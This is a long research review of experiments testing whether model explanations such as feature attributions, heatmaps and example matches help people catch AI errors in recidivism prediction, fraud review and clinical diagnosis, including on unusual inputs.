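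To create out-of-distribution cases, the researchers trained the ICPSR model only on defendants aged 25 or over and tested it on younger ones as well. For COMPAS, the cut-off was 26. For BIOS, they trained the model on biographies of at least 281 characters and tested it on shorter ones too. They chose the cut-offs and the random sample of test cases to make the model's accuracy drop as much as possible, so a shift that nobody had selected might have smaller effects.

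The table gives the accuracy of people working without any help and of the model on the same cases.

| Task | People, in-distribution | Model, in-distribution | People, out-of-distribution | Model, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| BIOS | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

These cases were new only to the model. Participants already knew that some defendants are 20 years old and that some biographies are short.

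For each task, the researchers divided 1,296 people equally among six conditions. Each person practised briefly, then judged ten in-distribution and ten out-of-distribution cases. One group had no AI help. Two groups saw predictions and explanations during practice but judged the test cases alone. The other three saw both throughout, with either static or interactive explanations. The static explanations coloured the features or words that counted for or against the prediction. The interactive ones also let people change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see the prediction change.

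No group saw the predictions without explanations. Liu and colleagues refer readers to earlier studies for that comparison. Their experiment can therefore show how people behaved on unusual inputs and whether interactive explanations did better than static ones, but not what explanations add to a prediction.

On in-distribution cases, people did worse than the model in every condition and every task. On out-of-distribution cases the gap was smaller, and in a few of the recidivism conditions people did slightly better than the model, though never by a statistically significant margin. Much of the narrowing came from the model getting worse. On ICPSR, the model's accuracy fell by 13.4 points, while the accuracy of people without help fell by 5.

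Participants also agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often when the defendants were young. This happened in all six ICPSR conditions and in three COMPAS conditions. Liu and colleagues suggest that participants could detect the model's mistakes more accurately on these cases, but that can't explain the drop in every group. One of the ICPSR groups had never seen a prediction, and two of the three COMPAS groups judged the test cases without predictions. Those participants' own judgements coincided with the model's mistakes less often when the defendants were young.

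A person whose errors differ from the model's can provide a check on it, but seeing the model's output appears to weaken that check. On young ICPSR defendants, people who saw predictions and explanations agreed with more of the model's wrong predictions than people who had no help. On short biographies, all three groups that saw predictions did the same. There was no prediction-only condition, so it is impossible to tell how much of this increase came from the explanations.

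Accuracy barely reveals the change. In a task with two possible answers, let A be the model's accuracy, and suppose that seeing its output makes people agree with it k points more often, whether it is right or wrong. Their own accuracy then changes by

Ak − (1 − A)k = (2A − 1)k.

For young ICPSR defendants, A is 0.55, so a ten-point increase in agreement would raise accuracy by one point. People could therefore accept many more wrong predictions with almost no change in accuracy. In the recidivism tasks, Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between any of the conditions.

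The pattern was different for biographies. People generally agreed with the model more often on short biographies than on long ones, but the difference was under four percentage points and significant in only one condition. Liu and colleagues suggest that people relied on the model more for short texts because they felt less sure of their own answers. This explanation doesn't fit well with the results from people who had no help. They were more accurate on short biographies (68.4%) than on long ones (63.5%), and they also agreed more often with the model's correct predictions on the short ones, though they never saw those predictions. Some short biographies may just state a person's job more clearly.

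### What the interactive explanations changed

People who could experiment with the model were more likely to find its help useful in both recidivism tasks. But they were no more accurate than people with static explanations, and they accepted the model's wrong predictions about as often.

After the recidivism tasks, participants named the three features that had most influenced their decisions. In the ICPSR task, people who had used interactive explanations were more likely to name age and type of offence and less likely to name prior convictions, which are among the best predictors in the data. In the COMPAS task, they were more likely to name race and sex. Liu and colleagues worry that the interactive explanations reinforced existing biases, although they acknowledge that race is correlated with the outcome in COMPAS, so some of the attention to it may have been justified.

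The unusual defendants were unusual because of their age, but the display gave participants no good way to use their attention to age. They could move a slider to change a defendant's age and see a new prediction. The prediction for a 20-year-old looked like any other, even though the training data included nobody that young, so participants couldn't tell from the display whether the model had any basis for it.

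In a pilot study with 15 participants, people tended to disagree with the model when an explanation contradicted their intuitions. One participant rejected a prediction because the model treated a drug offence, which the participant considered minor, as a sign that the defendant would violate the terms of release. Another could not see why a violent offence should count in a defendant's favour. Liu and colleagues suggest that it might, because people facing serious consequences may be more careful. A conflict between an explanation and a reviewer's beliefs is often the best available sign of a fault, but in tasks like this one the reviewer's beliefs may be wrong.

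### Why another experiment found more reliance

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied covariate shift, where the inputs change but their relationship to outcomes stays the same. They found that people relied on a model more when the data was out-of-distribution than when it was in-distribution. This looks like the opposite of what happened with young defendants.

The two results can both be correct, because agreement is not the same as reliance. A reviewer who already had the same answer as the model agrees with it without relying on it. To measure reliance, researchers need to know what the person thought before seeing the output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues collected that information in their third apartment experiment and calculated the weight of advice,

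|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|,

where u₁ is the person's first estimate, u₂ is the final one and m is the model's prediction. A value of 0 means the person ignored the model and 1 means the person adopted its answer. Liu and colleagues did not collect first answers from people who later saw the predictions, so their agreement figures combine what people already thought with what the model persuaded them to think.

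An invented example shows how people's final agreement with a model can fall even as they become more willing to switch to its answer. Suppose people's first answers match the model's in 70% of ordinary cases and 50% of unusual ones. When the answers differ, people switch to the model's 20% of the time in ordinary cases and 40% of the time in unusual ones, because they are less sure of themselves in unusual cases. Final agreement is then 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 76% for ordinary cases and 50 + 0.4 × 50 = 70% for unusual ones.

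The kind of task probably matters too. An unusual input can make a model's answer look absurd, such as a very high price for a tiny apartment, which gives reviewers reason to trust their own judgment. It can also leave them with no basis for judging the answer, in which case they are likely to defer to the model. A reviewer facing a novel failure could be in either situation, so neither experiment supports a general rule that people become more careful on unfamiliar data.

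### Explanations based on examples

The most favourable result for explanations in this area comes from image recognition. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual Correspondence-based Explanations Improve AI Robustness and Human-AI Team Accuracy*, built classifiers that match a new image to training images part by part. The matches determine the label and also serve as the explanation. A reviewer who doubts that a bird is a sparrow can see which patches of its plumage the model matched to which patches of known sparrows.

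The classifiers were 1 to 4 points more accurate than a standard network and a simpler nearest-neighbour method on out-of-distribution images, but 1 to 2 points less accurate on in-distribution ones. In a separate user study, the explanations helped people reject wrong decisions more accurately than any other method tested. People and the model together also did better than either alone, which is rare in this field.

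The study with people shows that an explanation can help them catch wrong outputs, at least when they can check the match by eye. But it used two standard image collections, ImageNet and the bird photographs in CUB, so it doesn't show whether explanations would also help people catch errors on unusual images. The gain on out-of-distribution images was the model's alone, with no reviewer involved.

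Examples do not always have this effect. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared showing people only the prediction, a condition missing from the work on defendants, with adding explanations based on features, examples or both. The researchers found no evidence that any of the three explanation types improved reliance. People relied more on wrong advice when the explanations contained examples, even though these explanations seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret. The results may differ because the matched patches give people something specific to check, whereas a similar example on its own may just make the prediction look plausible.

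### When the explanation is inaccurate

In the experiments on apartments and defendants, the models were linear and the explanations came directly from their coefficients. Any harm the explanations did therefore occurred even though they described the model accurately. Most modern models are too complex to explain this way, and explanation methods only approximate what they compute.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate explanations need to be for people. The study gave 200 people a task in which neither expertise nor common sense could help. Each item was a jagged curve of 200 points that a simulated AI labelled A or B. The label depended on a feature 30 points long, a peak for A and a valley for B, hidden among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap marked where the feature was but not whether it was a peak or a valley,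 so participants had to look at the curve under the colour to work out the rule.

The researchers varied the heatmap's correctness by shifting its coloured region to cover 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the feature. Each participant saw only one level of correctness. After 20 practice items with feedback, they predicted the AI's label for 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap with the true feature | Mean accuracy | Agreed that they understood how the AI works |
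|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | not stated in the text |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. At 70% overlap, the colour still covered most of the feature, yet people did little better than chance. No one at that level or below got more than 15 of the 20 items right. The drop from 100% to 85% was inconclusive, because the data were compatible with both no loss and a loss of almost 15 points.

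Even perfect heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 got at least 16 items right, while many others stayed close to chance. Only 12 of those 23 could correctly describe the pattern the AI used. People were also poor judges of their own understanding, since more than a third of those with the worst heatmaps believed they understood the AI.

Baer and colleagues' results show why it would matter if explanations were less accurate on unusual inputs, though the experiment did not test such inputs. Suppose a method's heatmaps overlap the true feature by 95% on ordinary inputs and 65% on unusual ones, and that one input in 20 is unusual. The average overlap would be 93.5%, which would look reassuring in an evaluation. If people responded as they did in this experiment, the explanations would help somewhat on the ordinary inputs and hardly at all on the unusual ones.

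The experiment leaves some doubt about that last step. Participants practised with heatmaps as inaccurate as the ones in their test, so many never had a chance to learn the rule. A working reviewer might learn from hundreds of accurate heatmaps and then see a misleading one. That reviewer might know the pattern well enough to find it without the colour, or might trust the colour more because it had always been right. Every condition included a heatmap, so the experiment did not test whether a poor heatmap is worse than none.

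The simulated AI was also never wrong, so participants had no failures to catch. Baer and colleagues propose separately varying whether the AI is correct and whether its explanations are correct. That would show whether people notice flawed reasoning when the explanation describes it accurately, as the coefficients did for the apartment with three bathrooms.

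## Fraud analysts reviewing card transactions

Unlike the laypeople who priced apartments and judged defendants, professional fraud analysts know what an odd case looks like. Two experiments tested the same three analysts on real purchases from a large online retailer. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) found that analysts became less accurate when they saw a model's fraud score, and that explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) made the test more realistic and found no benefit from explanations.

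### How a purchase reaches an analyst

The retailer's model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. It scores each transaction from 0 to 1000. The system automatically approves transactions that score under 500 (82.1% of the total) and declines those above 617 (3.2%). The remaining 14.7% go to analysts. Rules written for this retailer also send analysts some transactions from outside that band, equal to 6.2% of all transactions, but most of the transactions analysts review are there because their scores were inconclusive.

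An analyst can look at the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the buyer's device and location, and the card's history. The analyst then approves the purchase, declines it, or escalates it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer.

The explanations in both experiments were feature attributions. Under the transaction details, analysts saw the six of 111 features that most influenced the score. Red marked features that pushed the score towards fraud, and green marked those that pushed it away. The researchers compared three ways of calculating influence. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of a transaction and fits a simple model to their scores. TreeSHAP divides the score among the features using a rule from game theory, and TreeInterpreter follows the transaction's path through each decision tree.

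### The 2021 experiment

Jesus and colleagues chose 1,300 transactions from the review band so that exactly half were fraudulent. Analysts could only approve or decline. They judged 200 transactions from the data alone, then 200 with the model's score (the prediction-only condition), and then 300 with each kind of explanation.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good purchases declined | Average time |
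|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

The score made analysts about 15 seconds faster but 11 percentage points less accurate. With explanations, accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher than with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described this gain as statistically significant, but the original paper reports that it was not.

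The gain is also measured against a prediction-only condition in which analysts did so surprisingly badly that almost any alternative would have looked helpful. With the score alone, they declined 25% of the frauds and 19.6% of the legitimate purchases, so they could hardly tell the two apart. On the transactions that all three analysts judged, they agreed no more often than expected by chance, though Jesus and colleagues suspect that this set was too small to measure agreement properly.

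### The 2022 experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues recruited the same analysts and gave them transactions they hadn't seen before. This time 15% were fraudulent, the real rate in the review band. Analysts could escalate transactions, as they do at work. Each condition had 500 transactions.

The researchers also added two controls. In one, analysts saw six features picked at random, and in the other they saw irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp or whether the amount contained a 4. If lists help only by making people slow down and think, a meaningless list should help as much as a real one.

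Their main measure was percent dollar regret, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. Let F be the total value of the frauds that analysts approve, L the value of the good purchases they decline and S the value of all the good purchases. Then

PDR = [c·F + (β + δλ)·L] / [(1 + λ)·S].

Here c is the cost of a missed fraud as a multiple of its value. The researchers set it at 3, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. They put the chance of losing a sale after a wrong decline at β = 0.5 and the chance of losing the customer at δ = 0.1. A customer's future purchases are worth λ = 3 times the current one. A wrong decline therefore costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the value of the purchase, and a missed fraud costs almost four times as much.

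Suppose, as an invented example, that an analyst judges 100 purchases of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. The analyst misses 8 frauds and declines 10 good purchases, which makes 82% of the decisions correct. The regret is

(3 × $800 + 0.8 × $1,000) / (4 × $8,500) = 9.4%.

If the analyst instead misses 10 frauds and declines only 6 good purchases, accuracy rises to 84%, but regret also rises, to 10.2%. Approving every purchase would give 85% accuracy and 13.2% regret. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of performance when most transactions are legitimate. No condition in the experiment reached the 85% accuracy that approving every purchase would have achieved.

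| What analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good purchases declined | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
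| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

The score alone saved analysts 28 seconds per transaction. Most of that came from fewer escalations, since the researchers added ten minutes for each one. The score also made analysts more accurate because they declined fewer good purchases, but they didn't catch more frauds, so regret didn't fall significantly.

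None of the three explanation methods significantly changed regret, accuracy or the share of frauds caught. The result for regret held under other plausible costs for each kind of mistake. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed analysts down by about 16 and 14 seconds, respectively. Analysts had about the same regret and accuracy with random features as with real explanations.

These results are good evidence against a large benefit from explanations, but they can't rule out harm. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with real explanations. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the standard error of the difference between two conditions is about eight points, and a real drop of ten points could easily have gone undetected.

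The order of the conditions also matters. With only three analysts, the researchers couldn't assign different people to different conditions, so everyone saw the data alone first, then the score, then the explanations, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the meaningless lists. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the time they saw those lists, which could account for some of TreeSHAP's slowness. In interviews, one analyst described giving up on explanations that made no sense, while another described double-checking them.

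### Why the two experiments disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to their more realistic design, especially the fraud rate and the measure of success. The fraud rate affects accuracy directly. If p is the share of transactions that are fraudulent,

accuracy = p × (frauds caught) + (1 − p) × (good purchases approved).

Catching frauds counts for half of the accuracy figure at p = 0.5, but only 15% at p = 0.15. This doesn't fully explain why the 2021 and 2022 results differ. If half of the 2022 sample had been fraudulent, the same catch and decline rates would have given an accuracy of 68.7% with the score alone and 63.9% to 65.4% with explanations. Explanations would then have looked harmful, whereas in 2021 they looked helpful.

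The analysts must have behaved differently, most of all in the prediction-only condition, where they caught 25% of frauds in 2021 and 49% in 2022. Expectations may have contributed, since analysts used to seeing fraud in about one case in seven would approve too many transactions in a sample where half the cases were fraudulent. In 2022 they also had more practice and could escalate difficult cases. The difference could also be due to chance, as the 2021 condition contained only about 100 frauds.

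In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked people to judge whether a classifier's alerts were correct. SHAP explanations made no significant difference to how well they did, which is closer to the 2022 result. The model's confidence score remained a leading source of evidence.

### More confidence without better decisions

After each decision in the 2022 experiment, analysts rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They gave the top rating, "I'm sure", to 24% of their decisions when they saw only the score. With explanations, the share rose to 27% for TreeSHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME, and the last two increases were statistically significant. Analysts also thought they had better information with explanations. But they escalated about as often as with the score alone, and their decisions were no better. LIME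 produced the most confidence and the highest regret, although the difference in regret could be due to chance.

LIME's popularity in 2022 is surprising, because in 2021 the analysts had liked it least. Its explanations in 2021 used only 34 of the 111 features, and one feature appeared in almost 90% of them. A list of features that hardly changes from one transaction to the next is unlikely to show what is unusual about a new kind of fraud.

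Random and irrelevant explanations left analysts about as confident as the score alone did, and analysts rated the information much lower. They could tell sensible explanations from silly ones, but this didn't help them distinguish fraud from honest purchases.

The analysts also pointed out that at work they regularly learn which cases they got wrong. Neither experiment gave them this feedback. In the analysis by Berger and colleagues, such feedback was associated with better results from explanations.

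### New schemes that nobody reviews

Neither experiment separated new fraud schemes from known ones. The data recorded whether a purchase was fraudulent, but not how the fraud worked or whether analysts had seen the method before. Even with those labels, there would have been too few cases of new fraud. If one fraud in ten had been new, each condition in 2022 would have included only seven or eight.

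A bigger difficulty is that both experiments began after the model had chosen the cases. A new scheme is likely to be dangerous because it looks ordinary to a model trained on older fraud. If it scores under 500, the system normally approves it and no analyst sees it, so no explanation can help. Let a be the share of a scheme's transactions that the system declines by itself, r the share that reaches an analyst and D the share of those that the analyst catches. Then

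share stopped = a + r × D,

and an explanation that raises D by B points raises the total by only r × B.

If the model scored the new scheme like ordinary traffic, the system would approve about 82 of every 100 fraudulent purchases without review, decline 3, and send 15 to analysts. An explanation that raised the analysts' detection rate by 20 percentage points would stop three more frauds. Even if analysts caught all 15, the total stopped would be only 18 of 100. If all the purchases scored under 500, analysts would see none of them, so explanations would make no difference.

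The retailer's extra rules catch some of these cases. If the rules picked transactions at random from outside the review band, they would send analysts about 6 of the 82. They could catch many more from a scheme that triggered one of the rules, such as one about unusual delivery addresses, and fewer from fraudsters who knew the rules. Explanations might even hinder analysts here, because the model gave the flagged purchase a low score, so an accurate explanation will tend to show green features that suggest the purchase is legitimate. Both experiments used only transactions from the review band, so neither tested this situation.

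A fraud analyst never opens the file on a transaction that the software doesn't flag. The retailer usually learns of the fraud later, when the cardholder disputes the charge, and by then the scheme has already succeeded at least once. Radiologists face a milder version of this problem, because they still look at the scan when the software leaves a lesion unmarked.

Checking some of a model's automatic decisions can reveal a scheme in an alert it wrongly closed, but not a scheme that never raised an alert. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022), an interview study, describes a model that closes low-risk alerts so that investigators have fewer to read. Dedicated investigators and risk owners checked the closed alerts.

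Random checks of approved purchases would cover the rest, but analysts would have to check many of them. The retailer's data contained 231,362 transactions from eight weeks in 2019, and the system would have approved about 190,000 of them automatically. If 95 of those approved transactions belonged to a new scheme, a random check of 1,000 would have a 39% chance of including at least one, and the analyst would still have to recognise it as fraud.

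More careful measures of uncertainty can still fail to flag new schemes for review. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which gives each transaction a set of possible labels that includes the true one at a target rate. A person reviews the case when the set includes both "laundering" and "legitimate". At the paper's main target of 90%, most transactions received a single label and only a small share went to people. The target rate holds for data like that used to set up the method, so a new scheme could receive a single, wrong label and never reach a reviewer.

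### Recent work on fraud and laundering alerts

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that tests whether explanations help human analysts catch new schemes or keep up with changing fraud patterns. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, reviewed 18 sources on the use of language models against fraud. Only three had evidence from human reviewers, users or whole investigations, and only one dealt directly with changing patterns. Gabani lists a controlled study of reviewers' accuracy and over-reliance as future work.

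Several recent projects asked professionals what they thought of explanations. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 specialists compared a list of features with a written rationale for the same suspicious cryptocurrency transactions and rated them on qualities such as trust and clarity. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026) reports that SHAP explanations made experts more confident and improved their audit records. The 2022 experiment is a reason to discount both results, because its analysts also became more confident but did not make better decisions.

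A more practical test comes from *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), which describes a system for finding money mules, people who move stolen money through their own accounts. Three full-time analysts used it for a month. It produced 302 alerts with a yield rate of 89%, compared with 211 alerts and a yield rate of 61% for the older rules. The new system had a different detection model as well as written explanations, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the explanations added.

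The analysts' comments are more relevant to novel failures. They said the written explanations drew attention to "specific non-financial red flags that we may not typically monitor". If so, reviewers can learn from an explanation about a warning sign that is new to them, as long as the model already uses it. This benefit is plausible, but the study did not measure whether analysts caught more fraud because of it.

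Two other studies examined changing or added patterns, but neither involved human reviewers. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) divided a public set of card transactions into a training period and four later ones. In each later period, between 54% and 70% of the features had shifted, but Ozechi found no sign that their relationship to fraud had changed. To test an explanation, Ozechi replaced its five top-ranked features with typical values and measured how much the model's score changed. Explanations made for the original model were less faithful to a retrained model than new explanations were, but the gap did not grow over time.

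An analyst who has learned from old explanations may therefore have a slightly outdated understanding of the current model. A short list of features like the one the retailer's analysts saw would also omit most of what influenced the score, since the top five features in the original model accounted for only about 18% of the total importance. However, Ozechi's results concern changes in ordinary traffic more than new kinds of fraud.

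Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, added rings of colluding accounts to simulated mobile payments. A classifier that treated each payment separately caught 30 of the 39 test payments from the rings. With extra features describing how accounts were connected, it caught all 39. The rings were not new to either version, since the training data included other payments from them. But the example still shows a failure that an explanation could not express, because a list of the first classifier's features would not have included connections between accounts.

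Sharma also gave 60 uncertain cases to an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from 2024. The agent could look up the transaction, the classifier's score and explanation, the connected accounts, and similar past cases. It then gave a verdict with written reasons. It was right in 39 cases, while following the classifier's score would have been right in 43. The agent overruled the score eight times and was wrong in six.

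In all eight cases, the classifier had leaned towards fraud, but the agent cleared the payment because it resembled a legitimate example more closely than a fraudulent one. One was a large withdrawal sent to an account that had received money from nine different senders. The agent noted that this could be suspicious and called the classifier's score the strongest evidence, but still cleared the withdrawal, which was fraudulent. If a new scheme imitated honest customers, the agent could give equally reassuring reasons for clearing it. A newer model might weigh the evidence better. Sharma did not test whether human analysts would have accepted the agent's reasons.

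## Clinicians shown a biased diagnostic model with heatmaps

The fraud experiments could not separate new schemes from old ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the fault themselves, as Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) did in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised experiment published in JAMA. They gave 457 hospital clinicians advice from a model that was sometimes badly biased, and gave about half of them heatmaps that should have exposed the bias.

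### Three planted biases

Physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states took part online between April 2022 and January 2023. Each read up to nine short case descriptions (vignettes) of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. Each vignette included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was to be a cause.

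Clinicians judged the first two patients unaided, which gave a baseline. For the next six, a model scored each of the three diagnoses from 0 to 100. The scores came from a standard model for three of these patients and from a biased model for the other three, and the clinicians did not know which. The 231 clinicians in the prediction-only condition saw only the scores, and the other 226 also saw heatmaps.

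The trial's registration, as copied on the website Syfrah, lists three biases, and each clinician saw only one of them. One model gave a high pneumonia score to every patient aged 80 or over. Another gave a high heart-failure score to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more. The third gave a high COPD score whenever the researchers had applied a particular image filter to the X-ray. In each case, the scores for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model.

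For a patient with pneumonia, the standard model's heatmap highlighted an area of the lung that doctors consider relevant. To create the age-biased model, the researchers trained a model to predict age and presented its output as a pneumonia score, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heatmap highlighted the bones, whose density declines with age, and left the lungs uncoloured. The biased heart-failure model's heatmap highlighted body fat, one of the researchers told Axios in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

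Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these heatmaps obvious and had expected clinicians to notice them and discount the scores. Nobody had warned the reviewers about the failure, so it was new to them, but a heatmap could easily show it for age and weight. The image filter is harder to show because it alters the whole X-ray, and a heatmap can only mark specific places.

### What the heatmaps changed

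| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, scores only | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, scores only | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model did serious harm with or without heatmaps. Jabbour and colleagues estimate that heatmaps made a difference of 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2) and conclude that the heatmaps did not mitigate the harm.

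The experiment rules out heatmaps fully offsetting the harm from the biased model, but it leaves open whether they helped at all. At the top of the interval, heatmaps would have recovered 7.2 of the 11.3 lost points, or nearly two-thirds. At the bottom, they would have made things somewhat worse. Many people have concluded that explanations are useless against a biased model, but this range is too wide to support that.

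The result is also poor evidence that explanations help only when the model is behaving normally. Heatmaps added 1.5 points (4.4 − 2.9) with the standard model, so the estimated benefit was no smaller for the biased model. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives the 1.5 points a range of about −2 to 5, so neither benefit is clearly above zero and the two can't be told apart. The two benefits also depend on different skills, because a clinician gains from the standard model mostly by accepting good advice and from a heatmap of the biased model by resisting bad advice.

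Most of the lost accuracy came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. That fits the design, in which every bias raised a score. A bias can also lower scores. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, gives the example of a model that learns to underrate heart failure in women because doctors have underdiagnosed it in them. Clinicians in this experiment saw a heatmap only when a score was above 50, so if that bias had lowered a woman's score to 30, they would have had no heatmap to inspect.

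### Why clinicians did not recover

Eye-tracking evidence makes it less likely, at least in a realistic setting, that the clinicians ignored the heatmaps. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin for a patient. The physicians chose doses of two drugs, then saw an AI's recommended doses beside four kinds of explanation and could revise their choices. Some recommendations were deliberately unsafe.

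The physicians looked at each kind of explanation three to six times as much as chance would predict from its size. They looked more at the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe (962 fixations on average, against 704 when it was safe), but nearly all of the increase went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was too small to confirm this difference. The physicians evidently noticed something wrong with the dose, but they didn't clearly turn to the explanations to find out what. Their ratings of the explanations' usefulness were unrelated to how much they had looked at them.

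Explanations can also draw attention away from the case. In an eye-tracking study of nurse scheduling, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants with explanations spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan. They accepted as much of the AI's advice as before. The researchers suspect that the explanation replaced checking, as the coefficients may have done for people pricing apartments. If that had been the main effect in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, heatmaps should have lowered accuracy, but the estimate leans toward higher accuracy.

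Perhaps the clinicians looked at the heatmaps but did not understand them. Two-thirds of participants did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Someone unaware of such bias might take heatmap colour on the ribs for a technical quirk. Jabbour favours this kind of account, and the researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might have understood the heatmaps better than the people making treatment decisions.

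Ignorance about AI is unlikely to be the only reason clinicians are misled. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which a model's erroneous advice misled physicians even though they had training in AI literacy. However, a general course is not the same as practice in reading heatmaps. Specialists also struggle with some displays. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of how radiologists judge the spread of a cancer, one type of explanation let them verify individual lesions but not the logic used to determine the stage from those lesions. A more abstract display exposed faults in the overall decision-making, but the radiologists found it hard to interpret.

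It's also possible that clinicians saw the odd region and found a reason for it. Obesity raises the risk of heart failure, and pneumonia is common in very old people. A doctor who sees colour on body fat or thin bones could reasonably conclude that the model has picked up a real risk factor. But in these models, the risk factor determined the diagnosis regardless of the state of the lungs. To see that in a heatmap, the doctor has to notice that colour is missing where it ought to be.

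This explanation has the least direct evidence, although some practitioners who examined the faulty bird classifier also gave its features the benefit of the doubt. The filter bias offers a partial test, because an image filter has no medical connection to COPD. If clinicians had been finding medical reasons for the highlighted areas, heatmaps should have helped more with the filter than with age or weight. But only about 75 clinicians would have seen heatmaps for each bias, and the filter was the hardest of the three biases to show in a heatmap.

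Reviewers may also become suspicious without knowing the right answer. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, asked 31 medical geneticists to identify genetic syndromes from photographs of children's faces. The geneticists answered alone, then again after seeing a model's prediction. Thirteen of them also saw heatmaps and scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had affected the prediction. The researchers deliberately included images that the model got wrong.

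On those images, the model's wrong predictions changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. The net loss was 21.3 correct answers per hundred with predictions alone and 20.5 with explanations, which is practically the same. The geneticists' confidence, rated on a five-point scale, fell by 0.15 points with explanations and by 0.06 without. Heatmaps may therefore have raised some doubt about the model's mistakes, but the doubt did not lead to more correct diagnoses. In a hospital, a doubtful doctor could order another test or ask a colleague, and a study that records only the final diagnosis would miss that benefit.

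### Radiologists and factory workers with better results

The strongest evidence for heatmaps in medicine comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They asked 113 US radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. Everyone saw an AI score, and a random half also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on X-rays with lesions and accuracy on those without, was 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% without (p = 0.010).

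Both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the gain must have come entirely from the others. Since balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates, accuracy on X-rays without lesions was

2 × 83.8 − 90.4 = 77.2% with heatmaps, and 2 × 79.1 − 90.4 = 67.8% without.

Radiologists with heatmaps raised about four fewer false alarms among the 43 clear X-rays. This is a benefit because a false alarm can send a healthy patient for a CT scan. This result does not show that heatmaps help radiologists find disease the AI has missed.

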